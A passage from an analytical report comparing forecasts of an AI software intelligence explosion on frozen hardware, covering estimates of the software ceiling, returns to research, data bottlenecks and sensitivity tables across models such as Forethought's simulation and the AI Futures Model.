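| More training data per synapse | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
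| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter, or adjustable connection. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points, if it gets one per second for 30 years. If the rule held for brains, a learner with a better ratio of data to parameters could match a person with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

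The relevance of the training material matters because a machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on machine learning, while an AI could study it around the clock. The material could also be better than anything a person learns from, and could include demonstrations of superhuman work.

The brain is limited by slow signals, by its inability to share connection strengths between parts as a transformer does, and by synapses that adjust only to their immediate neighbors. Evolution also found the brain's learning algorithm by blind search and had to fit it into a genome of about 10^9 bits. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the compute of a lifetime's learning adds 30 IQ points. Combining all the helpful mutations found across people might add 100 points, equivalent to ten times the compute. People also have to coordinate through language, whereas copies of an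 AI could exchange their internal states directly.

At the top of the ranges, extra data per synapse accounts for 5 of the 14 orders of magnitude. Data quality and physical constraints bring the total to 9.5. The three data items together account for 8.5, so a high ceiling depends mostly on AI having far more and far better training data than any person gets.

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of their range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the first AI researcher and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs. They don't identify the overlaps, but several are plausible. Extra data helps a learner less when its data is already excellent, and gifted people may be gifted because they have some of the better learning rules that the list counts separately.

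An experiment on small language models gives a rough idea of how much the gains might overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several training improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination gave 7.9-fold, or two-thirds as many OOMs. The same discount would reduce 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the cut that Davidson and Houlden made by judgment. It would also reduce the bottom of the range from 4 to 2.7, which they left unchanged. However, changes to a small transformer are a loose guide to improvements on the brain.

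Converting the ceiling into years of progress adds another uncertainty. Forethought counts each OOM as one year. Epoch AI's figures imply 1.7 OOMs a year, which would put the same ceiling at only 3.6 to 9.7 years of progress, so no run could reach ten years.

### Doubts about the height

Past gains in AI software are far smaller than these estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it has not documented a much larger gain over any period. Forethought cites this as a reason to doubt its own range.

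Epoch AI measured how much less compute is needed to reach the same level of ability, but the ceiling concerns how much ability can rise with fixed compute. Compute savings must run out sooner, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token. Davidson agreed that these measurements are therefore weaker evidence against a high ceiling than he had thought. He knew of no measurements of ability gains at fixed compute, though researchers could make them by training the best model that today's methods allow with GPT-3's compute.

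Other technologies have made large gains, such as the fall of about 8 orders of magnitude in the cost of a transistor between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors began far behind anything evolution had produced, while the items in the table start from the brain.

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the step that applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought discussion with Davidson, he objects that the rule's ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Davidson and Houlden's own figures also imply that, with total compute fixed, the ideal brain would have about 1,400 times fewer synapses and 1,400 times as much experience, which would take 45,000 years at one data point a second.

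That result doesn't refute the estimate. Davidson and Houlden concede that brains may scale quite differently from language models, but they find it very plausible that brains learn from too little data, because no animal lives long enough to get more. Still, the rule was fitted to transformers trained on text, and the brain differs from them in almost every respect that could matter.

Removing this item and trimming the rest in the same proportion lowers the middle of the range from 11 OOMs to about 9. The median run then makes 3.9 years of progress in its first year instead of 4.4. Tillman's objection has a much larger effect on the chance of ten years of progress, which requires a distant ceiling.

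### Algorithms that need larger runs

If the best algorithms improve results only in large training runs, the ceiling is lower for a developer with fewer chips, and r may be lower too.

Gundlach and colleagues measured in small experiments how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch to early transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to correcting the balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, and a factor of only 2.6 to all the improvements that helped equally at every scale.

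Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that, measured in orders of magnitude. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the total might have been only 20-fold. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the large figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

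Much of the recorded algorithmic progress may therefore have come from one discovery, the transformer, whose benefit increased each year as training runs grew. The measured rate then depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow compared with an ordinary transformer, because the advantage stays at a factor of two. A developer whose supply of chips had stopped growing would see a rate closer to zero.

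Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient, but Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gains to improvements that depend on scale. For example, DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth as many GPU hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on weaker chips, and its most valuable methods work best in large runs.

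A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that the transformer is a huge improvement even at very small scale. Its sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP supports this. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would still have discovered the transformer, but would have underestimated it. Such a laboratory might, however, miss algorithms that look useless or harmful in small tests. The AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones.

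In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson writes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which he thinks could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. But Forethought's middle value for r, 1.2, already includes a factor of 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware scale. Replacing that factor with one-half would lower r to about 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, whereas halving 1.2 outright would give 0.6.

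Scale-dependence could also make an explosion larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes each level of compute as making a new pool of algorithms usable. A freeze that starts when training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP might leave AI researchers with many more ideas to find than one that starts at 10^27. On this view, the ceiling on software progress rises with the hardware available when the freeze begins. Past rates of progress are then a poor guide, since estimates based on them could be too high or too low.

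### Whether data runs out

Davidson divides data problems into three kinds: too little data, data that isn't good enough, and data that doesn't cover the skills AI needs. He expects any of them to delay the automation of AI research, but he doubts they would stop progress from accelerating afterward.

He worries least about the quantity of data, because software progress consists partly of getting the same ability from less data, and a developer can reuse the same data in every experiment.

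The quality of training data is harder to increase than the quantity. Developers now improve quality by drawing on skills people already have, for example by paying experts to record their work. Once AI surpasses the best people, there is nobody left to learn from. AIs would then have to produce better demonstrations by thinking for longer, or design harder problems with answers they can check. This is easiest in games. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training.

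Gaps in coverage arise because AI learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs, and no such material exists for a new method it invents. A few AI-written papers would not fill the gap, because current models need many varied examples to learn something well. An AI might therefore match human researchers at working with transformers but fall behind them when working with a successor it invented itself. Davidson calls this a paradigm tax.

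Davidson's main reply is that these delays apply equally at every step. If every doubling takes 50 percent longer, progress still accelerates as long as each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is correct in the growth law, where a constant slowdown changes the pace but not r. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, and he calls such delays fairly minor. They would matter for Forethought's forecast, though, because doubling the length of every step in the median run cuts the first year's progress from 4.4 years to 2.4.

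The weak point is the assumption that each new level of data quality takes the same amount of the frozen compute, when each might take more than the last. In the median run, each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, so progress would slow from the start if the compute needed for data rose by as little as 4 percent with each doubling. A shortage of good data would also lower the ceiling, since data accounts for more than half of the possible gains beyond the brain.

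AI that is superhuman at AI research could still lack the data to do other jobs, but Davidson argues that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both Go and chess, though a network trained on one game can't play the other. An algorithm that learns as quickly as a person could get about 300 years of experience in a job from a thousand workers recording their screens for four months. Companies might refuse to share such data, but Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

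### The path to the ceiling

The steady decline of r is only an assumption, so the table compares the first year of the median run under three assumptions about r and three ceilings.

| How r changes from 1.2 | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0.6 after the first OOM and stays there | 2.6 years of progress | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Declines steadily to zero at the ceiling | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
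| Stays at 1.2 until the last OOM, then falls to zero | 6 | 11 | 16 |

If r declines steadily, moving the ceiling from the bottom to the top of Forethought's range adds less than two years of progress. With the ceiling fixed at 11 OOMs, changing the path of r moves the result from 2.6 years to 11. Forethought's random draws vary the ceiling but not the path of r, so they leave out most of this uncertainty.

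An early drop in returns is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect, and scale-dependent algorithms or rising data costs could also cause one. In that case, the height of the ceiling doesn't matter, because software never gets near it. If returns don't drop early, software reaches the ceiling within 11 months at any of the three heights, and each extra order of magnitude of room adds a full year's worth of progress.

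## Why the projections differ

Projections of software progress on fixed chips range from less than one order of magnitude of effective compute in five years to about ten orders of magnitude in thirteen months. The spread comes partly from the numbers that modelers choose and partly from the equations they put those numbers into.

### The projections side by side

In the table, an asterisk marks an unpublished figure calculated from a model's equations or inputs. "None" means the model's makers did not publish that figure for fixed chips. Where the published version of a model lets compute grow, its row gives the gains and times for the same model with its chips frozen.

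| Projection | Freeze starts | OOMs from software | Time taken | Where progress levels off | Compute fixed in the published version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, median run | Full automation | 4.4* | 1 year | Ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, at today's pace | 2.5* | 17 months | None | Yes |
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | Superhuman coder | About 10, by Forethought's conversion | 13 months | None | Yes |
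| AI Futures Model, research taste only | Full automation | 3* | Just over 1 year* | None | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, chips frozen | Start of 2027 | None | 12 years to the Automated Coder | None | Yes |
| Tadepalli | Partial automation | None | None | None | Yes, but the model covers only the compute that runs AI |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work* | 3.5 | 4.4 years* | None | No, it grows |
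| Kwa's model | January 2026* | 1.9* | 9 years* | No ceiling, but progress keeps slowing* | No, it grows |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Any date* | 0.9* | 5 years* | No ceiling, but progress keeps slowing* | No, it grows more slowly |
| GATE | None | None | None | None | No, it grows |

The starting date explains much of the spread. Projections that start at or near full automation gain between 2.5 and 10 OOMs within a year and a half. Those that start earlier gain at most 3.5 OOMs and take more than four years, because AI adds much less to the research in those models, or nothing.

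Projections with the same starting point also disagree. In Forethought's simulation, most of the speedup comes at the start, when the pace of software progress jumps eightfold. The pace then changes slowly, with each doubling at first taking about 97 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues' calculation has no initial jump, but each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, so most of the speedup comes later.

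Comparing gains in different units can also be misleading. In the first year of Forethought's median run, software gains 10.5 OOMs when measured by the AI labor it is worth. The table shows 4.4 because it counts effective training compute.

### One input at a time

Forethought's simulation is the easiest to take apart, since it has only four inputs. A smooth approximation gives the length of any doubling without working through all the earlier ones:

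length after n doublings = first length × 2^(p × [(N/r) × ln(N/(N − n)) − n])

N is the number of doublings between the start and the software ceiling, r is the starting value of the returns to research, p measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and ln is the natural logarithm. At the middle values, N is 88, r is 1.2 and p is 0.3. After 16 doublings, the expression in brackets is about −1.3, so the next doubling takes 0.77 times as long as the first, or just under nine days instead of 11.

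The initial speed-up enters the model only through the first length, which multiplies everything else. It therefore changes how fast a run moves along its path, but not the path itself. A run with a speed-up of 32 reaches in one year the point that the median run reaches in four.

The next table shows how much progress the step-by-step calculation gives when one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values. Progress is measured in years at the recent combined pace of hardware and software.

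| Input changed | Value | Years of progress in the first year | Years of progress after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle values | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| | 2.4 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| | 3.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| | 4 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| | 16 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| | 32 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Software ceiling | 1 OOM | 1.0 | 1.0 |
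| | 6 OOMs | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| | 16 OOMs | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Parallel-labor exponent (p) | 0.15 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

Halving or doubling r changes the first year more than halving or doubling the initial speed-up. But even with r at exactly 1, an initial speed-up of 8 brings 3.1 years of progress in the first year. Software progress never accelerates in this case, so there is no software intelligence explosion in the strict sense. If r is 1.2, the initial speed-up has to be at least 4.9 for the first year to bring three years of progress.

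Changing two parameters together can have a larger effect than the table suggests. If the speed-up is only 2 but r is 2.4, the first year brings 2.3 years of progress and the second brings almost eight. Forethought's published probabilities include late accelerations like this one because they count the year with the most progress in each run, but anyone watching the first year of such a run would have little warning.

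The ceiling matters most when it is close. A ceiling one OOM away, which is outside Forethought's range, stops the run after one year's worth of progress, reached in under four months. Raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs adds less than two years' worth of progress in the first year but nearly doubles the total after ten years.

The parallel-labor exponent hardly affects the first year, because r stays close to 1 for most of it and there is little acceleration or slowdown for the exponent to strengthen. Over ten years, a lower exponent leads to more software progress. The median run spends most of the decade slowing down, and a lower exponent weakens the feedback, which makes the slowdown gentler.

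### Differences in the equations

All those runs use the same equations, but other modelers use different ones. To show how much the choice of equations affects the projections, each row of the next table starts from the median run and changes one assumption about how research works.

| Assumption changed in the median run | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Labor replaces experiments less easily (ρ = −0.2), speed-up still 8 | 2.3 |
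| Labor replaces experiments less easily (ρ = −0.2), speed-up falls to 4 | 1.2 |
| Research labor makes no difference | 0.4 |
| New algorithms improve only the training that follows them | About 2.3 |
| No doubling of software takes less than a month | 1.5 |

**Labor and experiments.** Forethought's simulation fixes ρ, which describes how easily labor and compute replace each other, at zero, though Forethought's best guess is a range from −0.2 to 0. The 2.3 in the table is the result if labor and compute matter equally when full automation begins, and the 1.2 is the result if they mattered equally before it, when people did the research. In the second case, extra labor counts for only a fifth of research input by the time labor has grown 900-fold, and the initial speed-up is about half as large. A value at the edge of Forethought's plausible range can reduce progress about as much as halving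 r. Whitfill and Wu's data can't rule out such a value, since their two estimates point in opposite directions.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input to software research, so automating the researchers has no effect. Under that assumption, the median run has no initial speed-up and makes 0.4 years of progress in its first year, slightly less than software alone used to contribute. That assumption accounts for the whole gap between 0.4 and 4.4 years. Kwa's model, in which labor counts but people always remain the bottleneck, gives a result in between.

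In the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the standard AI Futures Model, a new algorithm also improves training that is already finished. Forethought's simulation takes a similar shortcut, since each software gain immediately enlarges the AI workforce. If each gain instead requires new training on frozen chips, the trained AI lags behind the software. That AI does the research, so software progress slows too. In a rough simulation, the retraining requirement cuts progress in the first year from 4.4 years' worth to 2.3. This result overstates the loss, because Forethought's guess at the initial speed-up already allows for some retraining.

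**The length of a round.** Ord argues that AI improves in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short. If each doubling takes at least a month, the first year can contain only 12 doublings, whether r is 1.2 or 2.4. If a month-long round can bring four doublings, the minimum length mostly affects the fastest projections. The median run is unchanged, while the run with r at 2.4 makes 5.9 years of progress in its first year instead of 10.3.

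Ord's other point, that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity, also depends on the equation. It holds, for example, if the AI's level grows at a rate proportional to the level times its logarithm, rather than to a power of the level. The ceiling in Forethought's simulation keeps the level finite with either equation, so the choice matters more for models without a ceiling, such as Tadepalli's.

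Models also differ in which compute they hold fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks. The revised AI Futures Model covers all three, so a freeze in it restricts more than a freeze in Forethought's simulation or Tadepalli's model, each of which covers only one.

Most of the models share some assumptions, and their agreement is not evidence that these assumptions are right. One is that software is a single quantity. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, which could take a lot of compute to produce once AI has to generate it. Another is that progress is smooth. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the approach behind the Full Takeoff Model, in which capabilities rise continuously with training compute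 and work on algorithms. None of the projections in the first table includes a sudden breakthrough that changes how AI works.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the superhuman coder about five years later than its earlier AI 2027 model had, and about three of those years come from changes to the model's structure. Including experiment compute, which the older model had left out, accounts for about one year, and giving partial automation less effect accounts for about two. The older model had overstated that effect because it mistakenly left out diminishing returns and had a bug that made early AI look too helpful. The other two years come from new parameter estimates and slower expected growth in compute and staff, at about one year each.

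After the superhuman coder arrives, most of the change comes instead from one parameter, how fast AI's research taste improves. The newer model still gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median, but it makes very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. The group attributes this to the compute growth that the model now includes. A hardware freeze would probably make very slow takeoffs more likely again.

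### Which inputs matter for which question

An input that matters a lot for one question may not matter at all for another. The table ranks the inputs for three questions, based on the runs above, and shows the modelers' own findings alongside.

| Question | Inputs, from most to least important | The modelers' own results |
|---|---|---|
| Does progress accelerate? | r, then ρ. The initial speed-up and p have no effect | Tadepalli: efficiency progress explains 45 percent of the uncertainty, growth of research input 11 percent, and no other input more than 2 percent |
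| How fast is the first year? | r, initial speed-up, ρ, ceiling, p | Forethought: three years of progress needs a good initial speed-up, and ten also needs a high r and a ceiling more than ten OOMs away |
| How far does it get? | Starting r, the path r follows as software improves, ceiling, p, initial speed-up | Forethought: the ceiling is the most uncertain input |

The first two questions depend mostly on r, which is very uncertain. At Tadepalli's baseline, a 6 percent fall in the efficiency return would rule out an explosion.

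These sensitivity results depend on the ranges the modelers chose. Growth in research input explains only 11 percent of Tadepalli's uncertainty, partly because its range is narrow, from about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Research staff across the whole AI sector has grown only 1.23-fold a year. If that is the right measure, Tadepalli's efficiency return rises from 1.07 to about 4.4. The choice of input measure would matter far more if the range included the 1.23-fold rate.

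Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show how much progress depends on how well labor replaces compute. The elasticity of substitution explains just 2 percent of the model's uncertainty, but that elasticity is between research tasks and affects only the capability return, which is usually well above 1. In the median run, by contrast, a modest change in ρ removes between half and three-quarters of the first year's progress.

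The path of r has the same problem, because Forethought's random draws always lower it steadily. Whether r drops early or late changes the progress made in the first year by about eight years' worth, more than the whole range of initial speed-ups does. Forethought's 57 and 18 percent chances therefore understate the uncertainty about the size of an explosion, even for someone who accepts all four of its ranges.

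In models that begin before full automation, the most influential inputs mostly concern how far away full automation is. The length of takeoff in the Full Takeoff Model is roughly proportional to that distance, which Davidson thought could be one to eight orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* draws the model's inputs at random 10,000 times and ranks their importance, but calls the analysis behind the ranking superficial.

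In the AI Futures Model, inputs that should affect only when takeoff starts can also change its speed. If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes as much work as the last, instead of 10 percent less, the Automated Coder arrives later, and the time from then to superintelligence grows from 2.7 years to more than four. This is probably because compute is growing more slowly by the time the later takeoff begins. If hardware were already frozen, the starting date would not affect takeoff in this way.
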